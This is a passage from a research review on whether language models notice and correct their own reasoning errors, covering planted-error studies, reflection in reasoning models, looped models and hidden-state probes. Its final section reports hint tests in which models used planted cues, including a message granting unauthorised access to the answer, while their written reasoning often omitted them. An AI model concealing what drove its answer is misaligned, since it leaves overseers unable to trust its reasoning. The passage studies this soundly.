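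A silent recovery does not show whether the model noticed the error. Claude's hidden states may have registered the mismatch, or Claude may have worked out the answer from the question without using the wrong step. One result favours the second explanation. When Yee and colleagues scrambled ten letters in the text before the error, Claude's recovery rate on GSM8K rose from 70% to 99%, and almost all of these recoveries were silent. The scrambled letters contain no information about the right number, so presumably Claude could find it all along and relied less on the written steps once the text looked unreliable. Instructing Claude to notice and fix mistakes raised its total recovery rate less, to 77%, but increased visible recoveries from 3% to 16%.

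GPT-4 recovered from errors much less often when the wrong result was repeated. It recovered at least 95% of the time when the error was a miscopied number that had appeared correctly earlier, and 74% to 79% of the time when the error was in the result of a new calculation. When the wrong result appeared twice, GPT-4 recovered only 26% to 54% of the time, depending on the set of problems.

Yee and colleagues conclude that visible and silent recoveries have separate mechanisms, because the experimental changes affected them differently. They also write that whatever increased one kind decreased the other, but in their own figures, larger errors increased both kinds in Llama 3.

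Planted errors probably make models look better at self-correction than they are. By the time a model has read "3 × 8 =", its hidden states usually favour 24 already, so a planted 22 conflicts with what it has just computed. When a model makes its own mistake, the wrong number is often the one its hidden states favoured. Planted errors may also be unlike the errors models typically make. Yee and colleagues examined 74 wrong solutions GPT-4 wrote unaided, and only seven contained a calculation error that later steps carried forward.

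### From failed revision to reasoning models

Early work on self-correction usually had a model answer a question, criticise its answer and then revise it. In 2024, Huang and colleagues found that models without outside feedback struggled to correct their reasoning this way and often did worse after revising. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, describe this result as perhaps the most direct challenge to optimism about self-correction.

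Reasoning models revise their solutions while still working on them. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, which it had trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, had begun to stop partway through solutions and reconsider them, using phrases such as "Wait... let's re-evaluate step-by-step". Researchers came to call these turns "aha moments". DeepSeek's distilled models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to do this too.

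Silver and colleagues compared how reasoning models and ordinary models handle planted errors. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model introduced a mistake, such as changing 1.5 to 15, and the original model continued the solution. In a second version, all models continued from openings that a different model had written. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
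|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

R1 lost only 7 to 9 points. An opening of 100 tokens is a small part of a typical R1 chain, so R1 also had more room to start again. QwQ, Alibaba's early reasoning model, recovered well from errors in its own openings but did worse than the large ordinary models when it continued an opening it had not written. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's training tied its checking to a particular style of text. The ordinary models also sometimes wrote "Wait a minute" and corrected themselves, which suggests that reinforcement learning strengthens an ability ordinary models already have.

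### Errors in the user's message and in the model's reply

A model may be able to recognise an error and still leave it uncorrected. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{same error in the user's message})}$$

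A value of 0 means that the model corrects an error equally often whether it appears in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and a value of 1 means that it never corrects an error in its own reply. The average across 14 models without reasoning training was 0.645. In one example, a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model explained at length why it is 2. When the same statement appeared in the model's own reply, the model ended its turn.

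Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer after 11.7% of the errors. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with thinking on. These models could evidently correct the errors when prompted to keep writing. The blind spot therefore arises partly because "The answer is 3" looks like a finished reply, and a model that ends its turn there generates no more tokens in which it could correct the error.

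Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several widely used instruction datasets, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these datasets, the blind spot shrank by 76%, even though most of the test problems were about mathematics and hardly any of the training examples were. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

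The result is much weaker for mistakes that models made themselves. When Tsui took mistakes that models had left uncorrected and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known the right answer to the rest, in which case neither "Wait" nor a change of speaker would be enough. Tsui accepts that the 64.5% figure applies to planted errors and is not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in normal use.

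### Finding the first wrong step

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes noticing that an answer is wrong from finding where it went wrong. Tyen and colleagues reported in 2024 that models could repair a chain of thought when told where the error was, but could not find it themselves. Samanta and colleagues suspected that ordinary chains are hard to search because they have no clear divisions, so they had models write their reasoning as a series of complete thoughts, each containing a single observation, calculation or deduction.

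In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, an oracle with access to the correct answer told the model whether each of its answers was right. If an answer was wrong, the model named the first faulty thought. Software deleted that thought and everything after it, and the model continued from what was left, for up to ten rounds. Across eight models and six sets of questions, this raised accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points. Llama 8B improved from 32% to 63% and Llama 70B from 62% to 77%. An earlier version of the abstract gave the range as 20 to 40 points, but the December revision lowered it.

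Some of this improvement comes from the oracle, which stops the process as soon as the model gives the right answer. This helps a lot on multiple-choice questions, because someone guessing at random among four options has a more than 90% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Qwen 7B gained 36 points on GPQA, where each question has four options, but only 7 on AIME competition problems, which require a numerical answer.

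In a more informative comparison, where both methods used the oracle, dividing the text into thoughts corrected 34% more wrong solutions than asking the model to quote the faulty passage from continuous text. But 27% of the attempts to locate an error in continuous text failed, for instance because the quotation didn't match the text, compared with less than 1% for numbered thoughts. Part of the advantage may therefore come from a number being easier to give than an exact quotation.

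When the model restarted from text that contained no errors, it reached the right answer 2.7 times as often as when the text still included the first error. A panel of three Claude models had judged where each first error was. Models may locate errors more accurately on easier problems, which would exaggerate the ratio, but the direction of the effect is consistent with the harm that repeated errors did to GPT-4. In one geometry problem, Qwen 32B identified step 4 as the error, kept a mistaken method from step 3 and got another wrong answer. When it went back to step 3, it chose a different method and solved the problem. A model can't delete text from an ordinary chain of thought, so if it notices an error, it has to continue with the error still in its context.

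Without the oracle, the models were much less successful. In their first check, they flagged 55% of wrong answers and accepted 89% of right ones. In later rounds they increasingly rejected right answers. The best version, which kept the model's criticisms for the next attempt, raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3.9 points for four of the six Llama and Qwen models, but not for the smallest model in either family. Accuracy rose by 16 and 22 points for the two GPT-OSS models, but Samanta and colleagues had switched off those models' usual reasoning for the first answer, so later rounds may have restored computation that the models would normally have done at the start.

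Deciding whether a chain of reasoning contains an error seems to be harder than locating the error. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) planted one error in short arithmetic and equation-solving chains, and a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters sometimes named the exact step, but it did not have to work out whether the chain contained a mistake. Samanta and colleagues identify that decision as the bottleneck.

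### How often reflection rescues an answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then continue for pages. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They marked each possible answer in a chain and counted the text between one and the next as one reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

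These percentages understate how useful reflection is, because most first answers were already right. Kang and colleagues also built a system that stops Qwen3-8B at its first answer, which saved 30% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. If the system recognised first answers reliably, 19.1% of them were wrong, and further reflection corrected about a fifth of those, after subtracting the right answers it made wrong. This gain seems worthwhile on hard problems, though the models reflected more on easy ones.

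Reinforcement learning hardly improved models' ability to correct themselves. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after such training. The accuracy of the first answer rose by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the benefit from later reflection rose by only 0.3 and 0.1. They also varied the share of training problems whose reasoning chains contained a successful correction, from none to all, but the models became no better at correcting themselves. Training that targets correction directly apparently helps more. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) trained models on their own critiques, selected using known answers, and then rewarded good reflection. Both accuracy and self-correction improved, but models with 1.5 billion parameters gained little.

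Kang and colleagues' method misses any correction that a model makes before its first answer, which may be when most useful corrections occur. *FoE* (2026) studied how reasoning models handle errors in their first solution to a problem and in later solutions to the same problem. In first solutions, 67.1% of responses to an error were true corrections, compared with fewer than 5% in later solutions. Of the responses in later solutions, 64.2% were fake corrections, which changed the wording but kept the faulty logic, and in another 31.1% the model declined to correct the error.

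### "Aha" moments and forced reconsideration

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for sudden changes of strategy at any point in a chain. They trained small Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning on cryptic crosswords, mathematics and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle, and collected more than a million chains. GPT-4o flagged those in which the model dropped one approach for another after a cue such as "wait". Such shifts occurred in 6.31% of chains and did not become more common with training.

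For the smallest model, chains with a shift were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the rest. This comparison is misleading because most of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, with or without a shift. In mathematics, chains with a shift were right 14.4% of the time and the rest 32.7%. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro adjusted for differences between problems, this gap shrank from 18 percentage points to 8, so more than half of it arose because models changed course on problems they tended to get wrong anyway. On crosswords, chains with a shift were right more often, but the difference was not statistically significant after the same adjustment.

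d'Aliberti and Ribeiro conclude that these shifts are symptoms of instability and not a mechanism for self-correction. The figures support the link with instability better than they support the second half of the claim. A model that changes course when a solution is going badly may still do better than it would have done by carrying on. Their evidence on R1 is also hard to use, because the paper gives its rate of shifts as 4.96% in one place and no more than 0.25% in another.

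d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also forced the models to reconsider, by running each problem again with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected about 23% of wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of right ones, and the net gain arose because there were twice as many wrong answers to begin with. On crosswords, the corrections only just outnumbered the new errors. The second run was also a second attempt, so the gain can't be credited to the sentence alone.

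The same trade-off explains why prompted reflection helps on some questions and hurts on others. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), researchers sampled several answers to each HotpotQA question before asking the model to reflect. On questions of medium difficulty, reflection helped when most or all of the sampled answers were wrong, and often hurt when at least half were right. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) likewise found that reflection corrected some errors but left others in place and introduced new ones.

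Reflection may have benefits that counting corrected answers doesn't measure. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) reports that a model with "aha" moments was much less likely to get stuck in repetition or loops on complex problems. This let it finish solutions it would otherwise have abandoned, whether or not it had found a mistake.

### A hidden direction that triggers backtracking

A model's hidden states must produce the word "wait", as they produce every other word. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for what leads up to it. They built on work by Venhoff and colleagues, who had shown earlier in 2025 that adding a particular vector to a reasoning model's hidden states reliably makes it backtrack. To find such a vector, researchers average the hidden states around sentences where the model backtracks and subtract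 the average over the whole set of chains:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{backtracking}} - \bar{h}_{\text{all}}$$

Ward and colleagues used a version of R1 distilled into Llama 3.1 8B. The vector worked best when they took it from layer 10, 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. So the internal cause is present before the model writes any word of doubt. The vector did not directly raise the score of "wait" as the next token, which suggests it represents something more abstract.

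They then gave the same chains to the original Llama model, which lacks reasoning training, and calculated a vector from its hidden states. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical. Llama's vector was about as effective as the distilled model's own at making the distilled model backtrack, but neither vector made Llama backtrack. Reasoning training had apparently connected an existing representation to a new behaviour, which is consistent with Silver and colleagues' view that such training amplifies what is already there.

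This vector is only part of the mechanism, since it was active throughout the chains, including many places where the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Tsui found a different direction in ordinary Llama and Qwen models, one that distinguishes the user's text from the model's own. Shifting hidden states towards the user's side made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. Adding "Wait" to the text also led to corrections but hardly moved the hidden states along this direction, so there are at least two ways to trigger self-correction.

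These results don't establish that the models backtrack because they have detected an error. Ward and colleagues measured their vector's effect by counting how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm", not by checking whether the preceding step was wrong or the final answer improved. Even random noise made "wait" more frequent. Boppana and colleagues found that R1 reconsiders less often when a probe's confidence stays high throughout, which suggests that uncertainty is one trigger, but a model can be uncertain about a correct step or confident about a wrong one. An internal signal would count as noticing only if it distinguished wrong steps from right ones, and researchers can use probes to look for such a signal even where the text never mentions a mistake.

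## Making, noticing and correcting errors in hidden states

Looped models let researchers see changes of answer that never appear in the text. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of loops, so its final layers can turn the hidden state after any loop into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. Cui and Ye used this to argue that a model can detect and correct its errors through hidden computation alone.

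### Thirty loops on a question about starfish

Cui and Ye wrote 260 multiple-choice questions on factual recall, definitions, logic and arithmetic, some of them deliberately misleading. Each question had three sets of four options. The wrong options were all plausible in the base set and unrelated to the question in the easy set, and the third set had no right answer. They ran Huginn for 30 loops on every version, with the options in 25 random orders, and recorded the probability of each option after every loop.

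One question included the fact that starfish aren't fish, and Huginn had to choose what they are from four options. It first gave all four about the same probability, then favoured "fish" for several loops before switching to "echinoderm", the right answer.

Cui and Ye call such a switch backtracking. They count one when an option leads for at least three loops in a row and a different option, which becomes the final answer, later leads for at least three. Switches occurred in 32% of instances with the base options, and those instances had 34% higher accuracy than the rest. The new answer was right in 52% of switches. They also ranked the wrong options by how close they were in meaning to the question. The abandoned answer was the closest wrong option 72% of the time, the second closest 22% and the least close 6%. They conclude that early loops pick whatever resembles the question and that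 later loops correct this choice.

### What the percentages imply

"34% higher" could mean percentage points or a relative gain. A switch counts only if the new option is the final answer, so accuracy should be 52% on the instances with a switch. If the gap were 34 points, accuracy on the other instances would be 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A relative gain of 34% is more plausible, since it would put their accuracy at 39%, a gap of about 13 points.

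Cui and Ye compare the 72% with a chance rate of 25%, because each question has four options. But they sorted the abandoned answers into three kinds of wrong option, and the three shares add up to 100%, so the chance rate is 33%. 72% is still far above chance. A more serious problem is that the three shares include no right answers. Huginn surely abandoned some right answers in so many runs, so the table probably omits them.

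Cui and Ye also write in their abstract that implausible options shorten exploration (the loops before Huginn's predictions stop changing much) by 54%. In the body of the paper, they report that base questions take 54% more loops than easy ones, which makes exploration only about 35% shorter for easy questions (10 loops instead of 15.4, for example). When no option was right, the probabilities stayed spread out, which Cui and Ye interpret as the model recognising its own uncertainty. A model that only scored how well each option fitted the question would produce the same result.

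Cui and Ye write that Huginn is more accurate "specifically because it revises", but their evidence is a correlation, and instances with and without a switch may involve different kinds of question. A better test would compare the first stable answer with the final one in the same runs and count changes in both directions. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a looped decision model, has such a count. Between the first and second loops, 15.3% of answers went from wrong to right and 6.8% from right to wrong. Over all eight loops, 20.0% of answers switched once from wrong to right and stayed right, while 6.5% switched once from right to wrong and stayed wrong. More loops helped that model, but about a quarter of these lasting changes made a right answer wrong.

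### How often later loops help

Huginn settles on an answer more gradually than most looped models. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, read the predictions of eight looped models after every loop. In six of them, the top prediction for 76% to 89% of answer tokens already matched the final one after a single loop. For Huginn the figure was 33%, and it took 8 to 11 of its 16 loops to reach 90%. Cui and Ye acknowledge that they studied only one model, and the pattern they found may be rare in others.

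Olszowiec and colleagues also measured how well each loop predicted the next token of the prompt, where the right answer is known. Huginn's accuracy rose from 45% to 62% and never declined. But after the first loop, the smaller Ouro-Thinking model changed 9.1% of its predictions from right to wrong and only 7.0% from wrong to right. *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers* (2026) attributes this kind of drift to errors that accumulate over the loops. Once a prediction is right, all the repeated layers have to preserve it, and any small error can make it wrong again.

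The models changed their predictions about as often on hard problems as on easy ones, whereas they should have changed them more often on hard problems if the loops were deliberating. In every model, the number of changes per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest of five levels of competition mathematics. The one exception was Huginn on arithmetic, where changes per token rose from 1.3 to 1.7 as the numbers grew from one digit to three.

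Yu, So and Park (2026), in *LoopCD*, tested Huginn's late changes by undoing them. Huginn wrote out solutions to GSM8K problems with 32 loops per token. At only 2% to 3% of tokens, the final top choice had not led in every one of the last 16 loops. The researchers replaced each of these tokens with the alternative that had led most often in those loops and let Huginn continue. This made 23.9% of the right solutions wrong and 9.9% of the wrong ones right.

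Yu and colleagues conclude that helpful late changes are more common than harmful ones. The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because Huginn solves only about a third of the problems. Out of 100 problems, undoing the changes would make about eight right solutions wrong and almost seven wrong solutions right. Replacing tokens can also spoil a solution for reasons unrelated to late changes. When the researchers replaced a few tokens at which Huginn's choice had been stable, 31.3% of right solutions became wrong.

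Premature confidence was a more common problem. At about a tenth of tokens, Huginn's final choice had a large lead early on, usually around loop 8, and kept a much smaller lead through the later loops. Penalising the tokens that an early loop had favoured raised accuracy from 33.2% to 36.6%, so the later loops had left some early errors that an outside correction could remove.

### Improvement without noticing

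None of these experiments shows that Huginn notices an error. Each loop receives the question again, so later loops could arrive at "echinoderm" by processing the question more thoroughly, whether or not earlier loops had favoured "fish". The formula in Cui and Ye's paper omits this repeated input and makes each loop depend only on the previous state.

Huginn may need little from its earlier states. Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise up to 50 times as large as the state from which the loops began. Huginn's answers varied in wording, but it produced broken text and refusals about as often as without the noise. Ouro, which receives the question only once, wrote broken or unrelated text when the noise was four times as large as the state. Huginn was trained to reach the same answer from any random starting point, so it can recover from a bad state without detecting that the state is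 bad.

Starting again from the question works only if the remaining loops can redo the whole calculation. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied small looped models on chains of up to 29 links between invented entities. Training had covered at most 11 links and given feedback only on the final answer. One model kept the current entity at a fixed position and updated it with each loop, so the researchers could check every intermediate result.

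The model made an intermediate error before the last link in 21 of 64 runs on 19-link chains and in all 64 runs on 29-link chains. It later returned to a correct intermediate result in 2 of those 21 runs and 22 of those 64, but it never stayed correct from there through the last link. Its final answer was correct in one of the 21 runs and none of the 64. This model also received the full input again at every loop, so access to the question was not enough for it to recover.

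Liang and colleagues suggest that the way the models store results makes errors hard to repair. The first model overwrites its current entity at every loop, so it has no earlier correct result to return to. A second model keeps its results at separate positions, but they soon become unusable. After a few more loops, the researchers could still read a stored entity correctly 96.9% of the time, but the probability of the correct next entity had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a particular vector to the hidden state raised that probability to 0.698. A written result stays usable because each new token's computation can draw on it from the lowest layers up.

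These models were tiny, and they failed on chains longer than any in their training data. Their failures are evidence that looping alone does not produce self-correction. A larger model trained to recover from errors might do better.

### Signs of error that the text does not show

Researchers have looked for an internal sign of error mostly in models that write their reasoning. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes a probe trained on written solutions to 100 competition problems. On 200 other problems, the probe separated Qwen 2.5 3B's right and wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.95. When the model rated its own confidence from 1 to 5, it averaged 4.87 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. In one solution, it calculated that 52 cows giving five litres each produce 260 litres a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 to get the weekly total. It rated its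 confidence at 5, while the probe gave the solution an error score of 0.93 out of 1.

The probe reached 0.79 from the first reasoning step alone, compared with 0.59 for a classifier given only that step's text. The researchers call the difference a concealment gap. But their text classifier relied on word frequencies, which are a poor guide to whether mathematics is correct. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger text classifier on complete chains from two Qwen3 reasoning models. This classifier used features such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, and it scored 0.77 to 0.78, compared with 0.81 for the paper's probe. A better text classifier may therefore be able to detect much of what a probe detects.

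Problem difficulty may explain part of the first-step result, since a probe that predicts failure before the model has made a mistake can't be detecting that mistake. The first-step estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.84 from 89 problems. To control for difficulty, the researchers generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones, so the probe detected more than difficulty. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the scores were much closer, at 0.50 and 0.45. For a distilled R1 model, right solutions had slightly higher error scores than wrong ones, but only 14 problems had solutions of both kinds and the difference was not significant. These comparisons used whole solutions, so difficulty could still account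 for much of the signal at the first step.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues examined answers that a model had reached partway through its reasoning, which is closer to testing whether it notices errors. They split chains of thought at words such as "wait" and trained probes to predict whether the answer in each part was right. For a distilled R1 model with 32 billion parameters, the probes' AUROC was above 0.9 on AIME competition problems. The probes generally carried over between sets of mathematics problems, but one trained on GSM8K scored only 0.56 on logic puzzles. The probes may therefore have learned what right answers look like in a particular subject rather than correctness in general.

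Zhang and colleagues could also predict, before the model had written an answer, whether it would be right. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe was about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through the text leading up to an answer, and its accuracy later peaked at 79%. As with the first-step probe, the early prediction is only a forecast, while the later one can reflect an evaluation of the answer.

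### Using the signal to improve answers

If a model's hidden states contain a signal of its errors, that signal might help it fix them. *Hidden Error Awareness* reports several attempts to use the signal. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Intervention | Qwen 2.5 3B, before | After | Qwen 2.5 7B, before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Steering hidden states away from error, best strength | 53 | 56 | 60 | 64 |
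| Choosing among 12 solutions with the probe instead of at random | 56 | 62 | 72 | 70 |
| Asking the model to revise every solution | 60 | 57 | 70 | 67 |
| Blending in hidden states from a right solution, half and half | 65 | 0 | 33 | 7 |

The 12 solutions included at least one right answer for 88% of problems with the smaller model and 91% with the larger one. Taking the most common answer solved 75% with either model, more than the probe did. Revision hardly helped, raising accuracy by one point even when the researchers requested it only for wrong solutions. Detecting errors can't have been the obstacle in that test, since the researchers had already identified the wrong solutions.

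The paper concludes that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The failure of blending only weakly supports this, because hidden states from one solution don't fit the text of another, and forcing them in can make the output incoherent whatever role the signal plays. The steering test is limited because the direction that best predicts errors need not be the one the model uses to respond to them. In another version of the patching test, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, but judging from the percentages, the test used about 15 problems, so the gain is perhaps two solutions. The experiments show that these methods brought little benefit, but they leave open whether the models use the signal in some other way.

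Selecting among solutions worked better in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, where Du, Dong and Ning (2025) started Huginn from different random states to obtain several solutions to each problem. They trained a classifier on the hidden states from all its loops, then used it to favour solutions it rated as more likely to be correct. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 32.6% to 38.5%, compared with 33.3% for majority voting. When Huginn judged its own solutions in words, accuracy fell to 26.2%. Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain the classifier's gain, because it chose among solutions to the same problem.

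The result still doesn't show that Huginn corrects itself, because a separate classifier made the choice. The hidden states also came from complete answers. On GSM8K, those answers must have included written steps, because Huginn scores below 5% when it has to answer immediately. The classifier may therefore have detected errors in the written reasoning as well as in the loops.

Zhang and colleagues used their probe to stop a model once it had probably found the right answer, which saved 24% of the tokens without lowering accuracy. They conclude that reasoning models encode correctness "yet fail to exploit it". This conclusion is too broad, because the saving shows only that the models often continue after finding a right answer. The models might still use the same information to reconsider wrong answers.

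### Finding the step that ruins a chain

A model may be able to tell that its solution is wrong without being able to locate the error. Subhnil and colleagues separated these abilities by sampling 8 to 16 continuations from points throughout each wrong chain. Some chains had almost no chance of success even at the start. Others could still have reached the right answer from every point tested. In a third group, the chance of success was reasonable at first but fell to 10% or less partway through and never recovered. A sign error in an otherwise sound solution, for instance, might cause such a drop.

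The researchers then tested a probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe rated wrong chains as more likely right than wrong 47% of the time when they remained recoverable and 81% of the time when one step had made them unrecoverable. The signal was therefore weakest for the failures where noticing one bad step would have helped most. Once a model fully treats a wrong step as correct, its hidden states may contain little sign of uncertainty for a probe to detect.

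Probes were no better at locating the decisive step. This step tended to come late, at a median of 70% to 75% of the way through the chain, so a simple rule could estimate its position from the chain's length. On the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five such probes gave a small advantage under one of two training methods.

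These results may underestimate what the hidden states contain. The researchers estimated each chance of success from a small number of continuations, so they probably mislabelled some steps as decisive. The probes also often read hidden states from slightly before the end of a step. A different probe, trained on the estimated chances of success, ranked the two recoverable kinds of failure in the opposite order from the same hidden states, so what probes seem to show about errors depends partly on how researchers train them.

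### A check that the model acts on

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) found an internal check in one small reasoning model that controls what the model does next. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 2.5 3B on CountDown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, such as 28 from 20, 14 and 40. The model writes attempts one after another and marks each as failed or successful. For example, it adds "(not 28)" after writing that 40 − 14 − 20 is −10, and "(this works)" after 40 × 14 / 20.

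A probe could predict the verdict with over 90% accuracy in most layers just before the model wrote it. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states could also change the verdict, although Lee and colleagues give only individual examples of this. They then looked at attention heads, the units within a layer that fetch information from earlier positions, and found that 25 of the 576 attended strongly to the target number in the prompt when an attempt succeeded. Switching off three of those 25 almost always stopped the model from recognising a correct solution, so it kept searching.

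The internal signal clearly affects behaviour here, which counts against any general claim that such signals only report on the computation. But Lee and colleagues ran the main test on 300 cases in which the model had found the right solution, so the test shows that the three heads are necessary for accepting success and is weaker evidence about how the model detects failure. In some cases, the model wrote that 62 was "not 62" and then gave the right solution, so the written verdict did not fully control the answer. Switching off other sets of heads could also disable verification, and Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole mechanism.

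The check happens in hidden states, but it compares two pieces of text, the result the model has just written and the target in the prompt. This is easy in CountDown because the problem states the target. Most reasoning problems don't state the right value, so the model would have to judge a step from its general knowledge or by repeating the calculation.

### Experiments that could establish self-correction

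Both written and hidden computation can produce wrong answers before reaching the right one, but it is less clear that Huginn's later loops respond to its provisional answers. To find out, researchers could run Huginn on the same question from different random states until two runs temporarily favoured different wrong options, then swap their hidden states and continue. If the later loops behaved the same after the swap, that would suggest the early favourite had no effect on them. Cheng and Zhang used similar transplants to show that a small latent model carried out a search across its steps.

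The evidence that models notice their errors is much stronger for written reasoning than for hidden states. GPT-4 often pointed out errors that researchers had planted in its solutions, and the CountDown model's internal check affected its verdicts. Cui and Ye found no comparable signal in Huginn. A convincing test would compare right and wrong provisional answers from different runs on the same question, at the same loop and with the same confidence. A probe trained on other questions would have to tell the right answers from the wrong ones before the leading answer changed. For written reasoning, the same test could compare right and wrong steps that a model had produced itself, since planted errors are easier to catch than a model's own.

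To show that detecting an error leads to its repair, researchers would need to remove the detection signal and see whether more errors survived. Right answers would have to stay stable, since otherwise the intervention might just have damaged the model generally. Adding the signal to a run with a right answer should also make the model abandon that answer. In a written chain, researchers could switch off the attention heads that check for errors right after the model makes a mistake of its own, then count how many mistakes it still repairs. Nobody has yet demonstrated the full sequence, from a natural error to a repair that depends on detecting it, in a general-purpose model, whether it reasons in hidden states or in writing.

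Looped models need one more control, in which researchers could give Huginn a hidden state that strongly favours a wrong answer, run it for 20 more loops, and compare its accuracy with 20 loops from random noise. If the accuracies were equal, Huginn would just be recomputing the answer. If the run from the wrong state did better, but only while the error signal was present, Huginn would be using information from the wrong state to correct its answer.

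## What the written reasoning reveals about the causes of an answer

A chain of thought may not show why a model gave its answer, even if the model needed the text to reach that answer. The program that printed Catalan numbers relied on its list, but the list did not contain the formula. Anything that influences the answer within a single forward pass can do so without appearing in the text. To measure how often the text omits something that influenced the answer, researchers need answers with a known cause, which they can get most easily by supplying the cause themselves.

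### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint towards one option. If the model switches to that option, they treat the hint as the cause and check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. The score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{switches where the text acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

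Models' answers also vary from run to run, so the hint doesn't cause every switch. Suppose the hint points to C, the model switches to C on 20 questions out of 100, and four of those switches happen by chance. A model that reported every real influence would then mention the hint for 16 of the 20 switches and score 80%. Researchers can estimate the number of chance switches from how often the model switches to an option the hint did not name.

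Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, before developers released reasoning models. In one version, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose B for the new question too. Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and that the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern led to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

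Reasoning models are better at reporting what influenced their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested whether models describe how a cue influenced their answers to MMLU questions. DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time and DeepSeek's non-reasoning model 7%. Chua and Evans also found evidence that responses become less faithful when models are trained with reward models, which are networks that score responses, usually according to what people would prefer. People presumably prefer an argument for answer B to a statement that the model chose B because the user seemed to favour it.

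Chen and colleagues at Anthropic got lower figures the same year. Some of their hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated option A. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer and could decide whether to use it. Across all hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and R1 in 39%. For the troubling hints, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. R1's overall score is 20 points below the one Chua and Evans reported, so it is hard to judge a model from a single percentage without knowing the cues and marking rules behind it.

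A preference for short answers can't explain the omissions, because the chains that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it. Chen and colleagues also found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. This is compatible with the idea that hard problems force models to write out their reasoning, because a hint makes a hard question easy to answer. A model that can't solve a graduate-level physics problem can still copy a letter from the prompt, and copying takes so little serial computation that the model doesn't have to write any of it out.

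### How the count depends on the counting

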